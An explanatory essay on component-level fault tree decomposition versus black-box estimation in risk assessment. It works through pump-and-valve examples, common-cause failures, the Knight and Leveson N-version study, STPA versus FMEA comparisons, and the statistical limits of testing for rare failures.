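# Component-level decomposition and black-box estimation in the risk assessment of complex systems and frontier AI

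## What does it mean to break a failure into parts, and what is the alternative?

Risk assessment means estimating what can go wrong with a system, how probable that is and how much harm would follow. Engineers use it on reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, regulators use it to decide what to license, and AI developers now try to apply it to their most capable models. The risk from common hazards can be estimated mostly by counting. Around 1970, some 55,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents in the United States, about one in 4,000, and that rate could be calculated without analysing how brakes or tyres fail.

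Some failures are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting past cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which gave the car figure, also put the chance that a given commercial reactor would melt its core at about one in 20,000 per year. No reactor of that type had ever done so. The study broke the accident into smaller failures, such as pumps that do not start and valves that stick, found a probability for each, and combined them. The alternative is a *black-box estimate*, which gives a probability for a whole system or outcome without modeling what is inside it. In both approaches, the *top event* is the system-level failure whose probability the analyst wants.

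### Risk as a list of scenarios

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* it would do. The risk is the whole table, written R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

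They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence", which the Reactor Safety Study had used. Multiplying can make a rare catastrophe equal to a more frequent small accident. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would treat them as the same risk. The NRC still works from their three-question definition, as Bartel (2016) notes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, and Paté-Cornell (2025) uses it too.

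Kaplan and Garrick also separated two ideas that are often both called "probability". A frequency is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined. They used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which they scaled with a lottery. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The person can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never, and would need some such scale to assign a probability to the first meltdown.

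A critic of any risk analysis can object that the real list of scenarios is endless and that the dangerous ones are those the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a final row to the list for "other" scenarios, with its own probability, so that the analyst at least has to weigh evidence about them. This is the problem of *completeness*, the extent to which a risk model includes all the ways the top event can happen.

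### A fault tree with two pumps

A *fault tree* is a diagram that traces the top event back to the combinations of lower-level failures that would produce it. For example, a cooling system might have one valve and two pumps. All the water has to pass through the valve, but either pump alone can move enough of it. The top event, "cooling fails", happens if the valve fails or if both pumps fail.

The words "or" and "and" in that sentence become the gates of the tree. The output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, says to use an OR gate if an event would by itself cause the next event up, and otherwise to work out what is necessary and sufficient and use an AND gate. "Both pumps fail" is an intermediate event, because the tree breaks it down further.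 The valve failure and the two pump failures are *basic events*, which each have a probability and are not broken down further.

Suppose the valve fails with probability 0.00001 and each pump with probability 0.01. Both pumps then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding the valve's failure probability gives 0.00011 for the top event, or about one in 9,000.

Analysts can apply the same arithmetic to trees far too large to draw on a page by using *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any event were removed. Here there are two, {valve} and {pump A, pump B}. The 'valve and pump A' pair is not minimal because the valve failure alone would stop the cooling. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) describes the calculation, which is to multiply the probabilities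 within each cut set and then add the results. The sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the case in which two cut sets occur at once. For the pumps and valve, the exact figure is 0.000109999, so the error is negligible.

The tree also shows where the risk comes from. A *contributor* is any component failure, human error, design fault or outside event that adds to the probability of the top event. Here the pair of pumps contributes ten-elevenths of the total. Making the valve ten times as reliable would only reduce the total to 0.000101, while making each pump ten times as reliable would reduce it to 0.000011. One contributor also dominates in Jahanian's example, a safety shutdown function with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. Of its seven minimal cut sets, the failure of both valves accounts for about 95% of the result, mainly because valves fail more often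 than sensors.

This calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. In general, the probability of two events both happening is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*, so multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 is correct only if the failures are independent. They are not independent if one botched maintenance job can disable both pumps (a *common-cause failure*). If the second pump fails one time in ten when the first has failed, the probability of the top event rises to 0.00101, about nine times the original answer.

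### From missile silos to reactors

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s for the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile. Jahanian dates the method to 1961; Boeing, which took it over, credits a Bell report of September 1962. The main concern was an accidental launch, which could not safely be studied by trial and error. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* set out to determine the probability of an inadvertent or faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to it, and recommend corrections. Its sample tree divided inadvertent launch into a launch sequence that starts when it should not, random failures that produce the launch events without any sequence, and mixtures of the two. Each contractor drew the detailed tree for the equipment it supplied, and an integrating contractor joined the pieces.

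Nuclear engineers had already had the idea and failed to make it work. Bartel describes a 1953 memorandum by the statistics director of General Electric at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium. The director argued that a disaster is the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, so one could study each link and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's subjects. Regulators instead relied on "deterministic" design, in which they listed the accidents they thought credible and required equipment to cope with them. In 1965 a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The lower figure implies an average wait of several hundred thousand times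 the age of the universe. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, shelved the work.

The Reactor Safety Study was the next serious attempt. The Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen wanted to combine fault trees with more powerful computers and a growing body of operating data. The work took 60 people three years and about four million dollars. It aimed to estimate the risk to the public from accidents at commercial nuclear plants and compare it with risks people already ran. The team wrote that these risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", because none of the fifty or so plants then running had ever had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. Data did exist on pumps, pipes and valves and on the errors of operators and maintenance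 crews. The team could use fault trees to estimate from these data how likely a whole safety system was to fail, even if that system had no failure record.

Rasmussen's team had planned to use fault trees for everything, but found them awkward for accidents in which several safety systems respond one after another and affect each other. So the team added the *event tree*, which runs in the opposite direction, starting from one initiating event and branching forward at each later step according to whether that step succeeds or fails. The main example in NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, is a broken coolant pipe. The reactor either shuts down or does not, emergency cooling either works or does not, and so on, until each path ends in a particular outcome. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years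 and the emergency cooling is the pump-and-valve system above, the path "pipe breaks, cooling fails" has a probability of 0.001 × 0.00011 per year, or about one in nine million. *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984) describes fault trees as laying out relationships among events, and event trees as laying out sequences of events linked by conditional probabilities.

Reviewers later criticised the study for overstating how certain its numbers were, but its combination of trees became the basis of *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), the practice of modelling accident sequences and giving them probabilities. Bartel calls the study the first full-scope use of PRA. Fault trees are now used well beyond missiles and reactors. Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015), in *Fault tree analysis*, survey more than 150 papers on the technique and mention data centres and web shops among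 its applications.

### What can come apart

Decomposition often means dividing a machine into its physical parts, as in the pump example. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg et al., 1981), the NRC's textbook on the subject, gives the example of a submarine, which consists of propulsion, navigation, hull and piping systems, each of which divides again. Physical components have a great practical advantage because the same model of pump may be used in many plants, so somebody has probably recorded how often it fails.

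An analyst can also divide a system by the functions it must perform rather than by the components that perform them. The NRC appendix lists the functions needed after a pipe break: shutting down the reactor, cooling the core, removing radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and removing heat from that building. The list applies to both reactor designs in the study, although they use different equipment for these functions.

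A failure can also be broken into the steps of a scenario, some of which are not failures of the system. In one of Boeing's examples, a plane with a faulty antiskid unit lands on a slippery runway in a strong crosswind, starts to slide off, and cannot correct because an engine has failed. The slippery runway and the crosswind are weather conditions, not failures of the plane. This may be the only kind of decomposition available for a harm that depends on events outside the system.

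An argument can also be broken into parts. The Reactor Safety Study admitted that it could not prove it had found every important accident. It based its confidence on separate claims: that it had located all the significant radioactivity in a plant, that a large release could happen only if fuel melted, and that it understood the physical processes that could melt fuel. A reader can doubt one of these claims without doubting the others. If the conclusion depends on all of them, each claim's being false can be treated as a basic event under an OR gate. Any probabilities assigned to these events would be degrees of belief in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, with no maintenance log to check them against.

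### Estimating the whole

A black-box estimate can draw on three kinds of evidence. The first is testing, in which analysts run the system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. The second is operating history. The Reactor Safety Study used this to estimate that an air crash killing 100 people or more happened about once every two years. The third is holistic expert judgment, in which an expert gives a probability for the whole outcome without working it out from parts. The Atomic Energy Commission resorted to judgment in 1957, in its first major report on reactor accidents. According to Bartel, some of the experts it approached refused to give a figure because they thought the probability was unknowable and feared that any answer would lend credence to the idea that it could be known.

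Black-box estimation has much in its favor, because tests and operating history reflect every interaction inside the system, including those no analyst has thought of. One of the handbook's authors had worked as a young draftsman on plans for minesweepers, where separate groups drew the hull, the wiring and the plumbing. When somebody combined the drawings for one compartment, they showed that a drain from the toilet above would keep the door from opening properly. Each group's work could look fine by itself, but anyone who tried the door on a finished ship would have found the fault immediately.

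However, a whole-system failure rate does not show the owner what to fix, and for rare failures the record is too short to estimate the rate. By 1975, reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was reassuring but far too little to establish a rate of one in 20,000. According to the NRC appendix, operating experience could not support the assessment on a "purely actuarial basis".

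### Where to stop

Fault trees also rely on black-box estimates, but for parts of the system instead of the whole. The valve's 0.00001 most likely came from counting failures among similar valves, without modelling the spring or the seal. Every other basic event in a fault tree is also estimated as a black box. Vesely and colleagues call the lowest level of an analysis its limit of resolution, below which "we assume no knowledge". An analyst could go on dividing a telephone into screws, molecules and atoms, but everyone stops at some point, and a black-box estimate of the whole system stops before the first division.

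The difference is therefore one of degree, and the analyst must choose the *depth of decomposition*, or how many levels to break a failure down before assigning probabilities. The depth can vary within one analysis. Rasmussen's team traced cooling systems down to individual pumps and valves, but relied on the general record of pressure vessels for a massive rupture of the steel vessel around the core. Boeing's guide instead breaks down the failure of an aircraft wing, calculating the rate from causes such as gusts, because breaking enough wings to measure it would be too expensive. Rasmussen's team found no convincing probability for sabotage at any level and left it out of the numbers. Kaplan and Garrick's itemised list ends with an "other" row, which is also a black box.

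The early manuals base their stopping rule on the available data. Under Boeing's missile plan, contractors were to go down to the level where the probability of failure "can be readily substantiated". Vesely and colleagues similarly advise stopping at component failures for which data are obtainable. They treat this limit of resolution, which sets the level of detail, as a separate decision from the system's outer boundary, which sets how much the analysis covers.

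This rule of thumb is sensible but not safe, as the handbook's own example of two amplifiers shows. They work in parallel, each fails with probability 0.001, and the system needs only one. An analyst who stops there and assumes the failures are independent would conclude that the system fails one time in a million. But amplifiers can fail in different ways. About 90% of failures leave the circuit open, which the other amplifier can cover. Another 5% are short circuits, and a short in either amplifier brings down the whole system. The remaining 5% are assorted faults that the handbook cautiously treats as equally bad. Single failures alone now give a system failure probability of 0.0002, two hundred times the earlier answer, so an analyst who stopped at the failure rate for a whole amplifier would have been badly wrong even though that rate was good data.

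## Which causes of failure appear only when the tree goes deeper?

The amplifier estimate went wrong because the analyst treated all amplifier failures as alike. The estimate for the two pumps in the cooling system has a different weakness. Each pump fails with probability 0.01, a figure that may come from excellent records on thousands of pumps. But the analyst can't tell from records on single pumps whether something that stops pump A will also stop pump B. To find out, the analyst has to break the 0.01 down into the separate causes of pump failure.

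### One power supply for two pumps

Suppose a pump's 0.01 probability of failure consists of 0.006 for mechanical failure, such as a seized bearing, and 0.004 for loss of electrical power. If each pump has its own independent supply, the probability of losing both pumps is still 0.0001. That is the sum of four combinations: two mechanical failures (0.000036), two power losses (0.000016), and one of each, which can happen in two ways (0.000024 each).

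Suppose the analyst traces the cables and finds that both pumps run off the same supply. A power failure, which has probability 0.004, would stop both. The chance that both pumps fail mechanically adds only 0.000036, so the probability of losing the pair is about 0.004, forty times the earlier estimate. With the valve included, the probability that cooling fails rises from one in 9,000 to about one in 250.

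The extra level only helped because the analyst noticed that two boxes at the bottom of the tree were the same event. An analyst who drew "pump A loses power" and "pump B loses power" as separate events and multiplied the pumps' failure probabilities would get 0.0001 again. Ruijters and Stoelinga avoid this mistake in their example tree for a computer with a spare processor and a spare memory unit. The power supply appears twice, and they shade both copies to show that they are one event.

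Going deeper can even make an estimate worse. Suppose an analyst breaks the pumps down into bearings and seals but forgets about electricity. The analyst then estimates a failure probability of 0.006 for each pump, 0.000036 for the pair, and 0.000046 for the top event. That last figure is less than half the shallow estimate and too low by a factor of nearly ninety. The shallow figure of 0.01 per pump included power losses because it came from counting pumps that had stopped for any reason.

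This can happen at any OR gate. Vesely and colleagues point out that the inputs to an OR gate are more specific descriptions of the output event, not causes of it. So whenever an analyst expands an OR gate, they replace a description that covers everything ("the pump does not run") with a list that may have gaps. The analyst can check for gaps by comparing the sum of the parts with the record for the whole. If the parts add up to 0.006 but the pump fails at 0.01, something is missing from the list. This check requires a record for the whole, which exists for pumps but not for meltdowns.

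### How the ranking changes

The deeper tree also changes the advice an analyst would give to the plant's owner. Vesely and colleagues define the *importance* of a minimal cut set as the fraction of the system's failure probability that it contributes:

| Tree | Minimal cut set | Probability | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pumps left whole | Pump A and pump B | 0.0001 | 91% |
| | Valve | 0.00001 | 9% |
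| Pumps opened up | Power supply | 0.004 | 98.9% |
| | Mechanical failure of A and of B | 0.000036 | 0.9% |
| | Valve | 0.00001 | 0.2% |

For a component, the analyst adds up all the cut sets that contain it and divides by the same total. In the shallow tree each pump therefore has an importance of 91%. (These figures can add up to more than 100%, because a cut set with two members counts towards both.)

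Adding a third pump that runs off the same supply would reduce the chance that cooling fails by less than 1%. An owner with only the shallow tree might sensibly buy one, because in that tree it appears to cut the chance of losing all the pumps from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Giving one of the two existing pumps its own supply would bring the total chance that cooling fails back down to 0.00011.

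Lambert, who had worked as a fault tree analyst on the Reactor Safety Study, wrote a computer program to produce such rankings (*Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, 1975). The rankings were meant for finding weak points, choosing upgrades and placing sensors. The program also accepted relative failure data, which is useful because engineers often know that one part is much less reliable than another without knowing either failure rate well.

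Importance measures can disagree. Birnbaum's measure, which Lambert covers, is the difference between the probability of the top event when a component has certainly failed and when it certainly works. For the valve this is about 0.996, since cooling is certain to fail without it and very unlikely to fail otherwise. Yet the valve contributes only 0.2% of the risk, though that risk would rise quickly if its maintenance slipped.

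### Rules for where to stop

A pump's failure rate gives an analyst no reason to check the cables, but several of Vesely and colleagues' rules for building a fault tree require that check.

The main rule, called "Think Small", is to go one step at a time, always asking for the *immediate* cause. Suppose a signal passes through device A, then through B and C in parallel, then through D to reach E, and the top event is that E gets no signal. The immediate cause is that D produced no output, either because it received no signal or because it received one and failed to pass it on. An analyst who skips this step and writes "D received no input" directly under the top event leaves D's own failure out of the tree. In the cooling system, "pump A delivers no water" splits in the same way. Either the pump has power but does not turn, or it has no power. The second branch continues outside the pump,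 along its power cable.

Another rule requires the analyst to consider three kinds of fault for every component. The component may fail under conditions it was built for, fail under conditions it was not built for, or work properly in response to a wrong command. When considering the second kind, the analyst might identify a flood in the pump room as another way to lose both pumps at once.

How far an analyst traces causes depends on where they put the system's outer boundary. The telephone alone can be the system when the problem is a quiet bell, but static on the line requires including the line. Vesely and colleagues warn that improving only what lies inside the boundary can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose the failures inside have probabilities of about one in 1,000, and the analyst has left out external events at about one in 10,000. If the designers duplicate everything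 inside, the calculated risk falls to one in a million. The external events are still as likely as before, so the system is about a hundred times less safe than calculated. Vesely and colleagues say that absurd figures like 10⁻¹⁶, the lower end of the 1965 reactor estimate, arise this way and only mean that the system will fail in some way the analyst did not consider.

The missing contributor can be routine. In another of their examples, hardware failures make a system unavailable with probability one in a million per month, and technicians switch it off for five minutes each month to check it. Five minutes is more than a ten-thousandth of a month, so the checks cause over a hundred times as much unavailability as the failures do. A tree that included only hardware failures would omit these checks, however deep it went.

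The usual rule is to stop breaking events down where there are data. Vesely and colleagues also suggest rerunning the calculation with a high and a low probability for the event in question. If the top event's probability barely changes, the analyst can leave that event alone. If it changes a lot, the analyst should find better data or break the event down further. Raising and lowering the valve's probability by a factor of about three moves the top event's probability only between 0.00010 and 0.00013. Doing the same to the pumps moves it between 0.00002 and 0.0009, so the pumps are the part to break down further.

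The test correctly identifies the pumps as the place to look, but it doesn't reveal the error there. Even the pessimistic pump value puts the top event at 0.0009, less than a quarter of the true 0.004. The pump data were fine, but multiplying them introduced an error that varying the inputs does not expose.

Deeper trees also take more computation. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events that had more than 64 million minimal cut sets. Analysts usually handle this by discarding the cut sets with many members. The Reactor Safety Study kept only those with one or two members when it calculated independent failures, and examined the larger ones separately for shared causes. If failures are independent, this loses almost nothing, since four pumps that each fail with probability 0.01 would all fail together once in 100 million tries. But four pumps on one cable all fail together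 with probability 0.004. A hidden shared cause would raise the probability most for the cut sets that seem safest to discard.

### Shared causes that nobody has named

Anyone can find a shared power supply on a wiring diagram, but many other sources of common-cause failure aren't on any diagram. One technician may fit the same wrong seal to both pumps, both may contain bearings from one bad batch, or dust may clog both. An analyst cannot draw a box for every such possibility.

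The usual remedy is the *beta factor*, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable its twin as well. If each pump fails with probability *q*, the chance of losing both is

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

where the first term covers the shared causes and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *q* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. So without naming any shared cause, the analyst gets an answer eleven times higher than the one that assumed independence.

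This is much better than 0.0001, though still only about a quarter of the true figure. Power losses make up 0.004 of each pump's 0.01, so β in this plant is at least 0.4. A value of 0.1 might be right for pairs of pumps in general but far too low for a pair that shares one cable. The beta factor is in effect a black-box estimate for shared causes. It can cover causes that nobody has thought of, but the owner can't use it to work out what to fix.

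The two approaches work well together. Once the power supply has its own box in the tree, the analyst can apply β to the remaining 0.006 probability of mechanical failure. Applying it to the full 0.01 would count the power losses twice. The chance of losing both pumps is then about 0.0046. If the owner installs a second, independent supply, it falls to about 0.0007. That is seven times what independence would give, and almost 90% of it comes from the β term. As the owner fixes the identified shared causes, the estimate depends more and more on β, which represents the unidentified ones.

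Vesely and colleagues describe a crude upper limit on how much dependence can matter, the "parts count", in which the analyst assumes that any single failure brings down the system and adds up the component failure probabilities. For the valve and pumps this gives 0.02. The same three component probabilities are therefore compatible with a top event probability from 0.00011, if the pumps fail independently, up to some figure below 0.02. For this reason, Vesely and colleagues advise caution about any tree in which every cut set has two or more members. Its result is useful for comparing designs, but the true failure probability may be much higher.

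### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The pumps at least had a cable in common. In software, separate parts can fail together without sharing anything physical.

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software reliable by duplicating it, as they did with pumps. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each independently fail on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

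Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

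Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two occasions. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of them too. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

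These programs had no code in common, and their programmers had worked at opposite ends of the country. But they were all solving the same problem, and some parts of it were hard for everybody. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line. On a preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs.

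This is a problem for fault trees, because an analyst could have broken down each program module by module and found no component that appeared twice. The common cause was a misconception shared by several people, and an analyst would probably have had to know about it already to include it in the tree.

The result came from one experiment on one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year's outside experience. Knight and Leveson said that it might not carry over to other programs. They concluded that calculations of the technique's benefit had to allow for coincident errors, not that the technique was useless. Some of the technique's proponents attacked the study anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating it. Butler and Finelli argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental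 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify the assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. The issue is relevant again now that language models write programs cheaply and, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, people have started generating many versions of the same program.

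### When every part works

In the cases so far, something has broken or somebody has made a mistake in building it. Accidents also happen when every part does exactly what its designers asked.

Suppose the cooling system has a controller that stops both pumps whenever the water in the supply tank drops below a set level, because running dry would destroy them. A pipe breaks and the water falls below that level, but enough remains to cool the core for the critical first hour. The controller stops the pumps anyway. The sensor, controller and pumps all worked as designed. The fault is in the requirement to stop the pumps at that level, which somebody wrote with ordinary leaks in mind. An analyst who asks only how each part might break could decompose the system into its smallest parts without finding this fault.

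Leveson has argued for many years that this is how complex systems now tend to fail, and that methods built around component failure are poorly suited to them. Her alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which she has been developing since 2004. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) summarize her view of safety as a matter of control, in which an accident happens when a system's human or automatic controls fail to keep it within safe limits. They list accidents involving the Therac-25 radiation machine and the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket among those to which software has contributed.

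The analyst first names the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what, showing both commands and feedback. The analyst then asks whether each command could be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when it would do harm, given too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each of these cases could come about. For the cooling system, the analyst would have to ask when the command "stop the pumps" would be dangerous, which leads fairly directly to the pipe break.

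A defender of fault trees can reply that the method isn't limited to broken parts. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a *failure* from a *fault*, which is a broader category. If a drawbridge opens at the wrong moment because its attendant told it to, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is a fault and belongs in the tree. They also describe a Civil War general who sent three messengers with successive versions of a command. All three arrived, but out of sequence, with bad effects on the battle. A fault tree could therefore include an event like "controller stops pumps while water remains".

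That seems right, but it answers only part of the criticism. In practice, the analyst still has to think of the event, and people easily overlook a branch that nobody has drawn. The categories of Vesely and colleagues include the wrong command, but STPA requires the analyst to go through every command and consider each way it might be unsafe.

The stronger reply is that STPA produces no probabilities. It helps answer one of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what can go wrong, but not how likely it is. A regulator cannot use a list of unsafe commands to determine whether a reactor will melt down once in 20,000 years or once in 200. The two methods therefore do largely different jobs. STPA can supply events for a tree, and the tree can then show which of them matter, provided that someone can estimate the probability of an event such as "the requirement is wrong".

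### Comparing the lists

Comparisons that test whether STPA finds more causes of failure usually include a third method, *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists every component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the system. The breakdown of amplifier failures into open circuits, short circuits and others was an FMEA. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that an FMEA is often a first step towards a fault tree because it supplies the basic events.

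FMEA has almost the opposite blind spot to a shallow fault tree. An engineer using FMEA would ask what happens if the power supply fails and see at once that both pumps stop. But because FMEA considers failures one at a time, it would miss a combination of two mechanical failures that are each harmless alone.

Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard safety assessment process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA found hazards that the standard process had left out, especially those involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson and colleagues developed STPA, so an independent comparison is stronger evidence.

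Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran one with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. Every group used each of the three methods once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had two hours per task to list the safety requirements that the software should meet, and each group handed in a joint list. The results, averaged over three lists per method, were:

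| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Minutes taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but found nearly twice as much, so the extra time probably does not explain the whole gap. The differences in the share of requirements found were statistically significant.

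These results call for caution because the students were beginners and three lists per method is a very small sample. The task also suited STPA, because it asked for requirements on controllers, while a fault tree is meant to find the causes of one particular accident. The shares in the first column add up to exactly 100%, which should not happen if the methods found some of the same requirements and the experimenters counted each of those once. The column looks more like each method's share of everything that anyone wrote down. In that case it measures how much the students produced with each method, not how complete their lists were.

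Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found much less difference. One author applied STPA to a car's automatic braking system, and another, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA to the same system. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. After matching the lists and merging some duplicate entries, the team had 30 distinct hazards. Both methods found 11 of them, STPA alone found another 11, and FMEA alone found 8. The team judged the results similar overall, though STPA gave more detailed causes, such as signals that arrive late.

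The hazards that only one method found are the most informative. Several that only STPA found involved a false signal that applied the brakes unnecessarily, which its questions about commands should reveal. Only FMEA found failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, though STPA might have been expected to find them because they concern who is in control. Only FMEA found an attacker who impersonates one of the car's sensors. FMEA multiplies ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and this attack received the lowest score in the table despite the maximum rating for severity. Neither method found any hazard from human error, perhaps because the system involves little human input.

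The study used only one analyst per method, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the methods rather than the analysts. It does show that a competent analyst can produce a list that looks thorough but misses many hazards. The STPA list lacked 8 of the 30 known hazards, and the FMEA list lacked 11.

Both studies also measured each method only against the combined findings of all the methods, so a hazard that no method found did not count against any of them. The length or depth of a list of causes is poor evidence that the list is complete.

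The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list. If it also found half of all hazards, its 19 distinct hazards imply a total of about 38, leaving 8 that neither analyst noticed. This assumes that the two analysts' oversights are independent. If some hazards are hard for everybody to see, as some parts of the radar problem were, the true number is higher.

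## How much can testing or operating history show without looking inside the system?

A test of the finished system can expose a cause of failure that every analyst has missed. Suppose the analyst of the plant with two pumps has overlooked the shared power supply, and the staff start the cooling system 1,000 times. The analyst's tree puts the probability of failure at 0.00011, so the staff should probably see no failures. The true probability is about 0.004, so they will probably see about four. If the tree were right, only one such series of tests in 180,000 would produce four or more failures, so the staff can conclude that the tree is wrong without inspecting the wiring.

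But the staff cannot tell from the count of failures whether to add a second power supply or a third pump. Once they rewire the pumps, the old record no longer describes the plant. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for the safety of self-driving cars, makes the same point about driving records, which are no longer valid statistical evidence once the developer changes the code. Tests also cover only the conditions in which the staff ran them. If the supply tank was full in every test, the controller that stops the pumps at low water never acted, and no number of further tests with a full tank would reveal the danger.

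### The rule of three

Four failures in 1,000 starts give a rough estimate of the failure rate. For the worst accidents, there are usually no failures to count, so the analyst has to work out how much can be inferred from a record without any.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time:

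(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*.

The 95% means that if *p* were above 3/*n*, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that *p* is below 3/*n*, though it is easy to misread that way.

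The 200 or so reactor-years without a meltdown by 1975 support a bound of 3/200, or one meltdown per reactor every 67 years. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate was 300 times lower. Reading the rule backwards gives the clean record that each claim needs:

| Claim | Failure-free record needed |
| --- | --- |
| Cooling fails at most once in 250 starts | 750 starts |
| Cooling fails at most once in 9,000 starts | 27,000 starts |
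| A reactor melts down at most once in 20,000 years | 60,000 reactor-years |
| A system fails at most once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but a thousand copies would still need 340 years for the last row.

### Software that must almost never fail

The most critical systems on airliners are usually required to have no more than one failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). That paper and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA engineers, independently argued that nobody could show that complex software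 met a requirement like this.

Software fails because an input triggers a design mistake, not because it wears out. There are no tables of failure rates for design mistakes as there are for pumps, so the rate has to be estimated by testing. Butler and Finelli set a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They then examined possible ways to shorten the testing.

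Testers can run a program until it fails, fix the fault and carry on, then use a *reliability growth model* to extrapolate future reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. In one of six programs that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed the first half-dozen bugs. By extrapolation, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before, so finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

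Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system, whose mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't takes another long run without failures.

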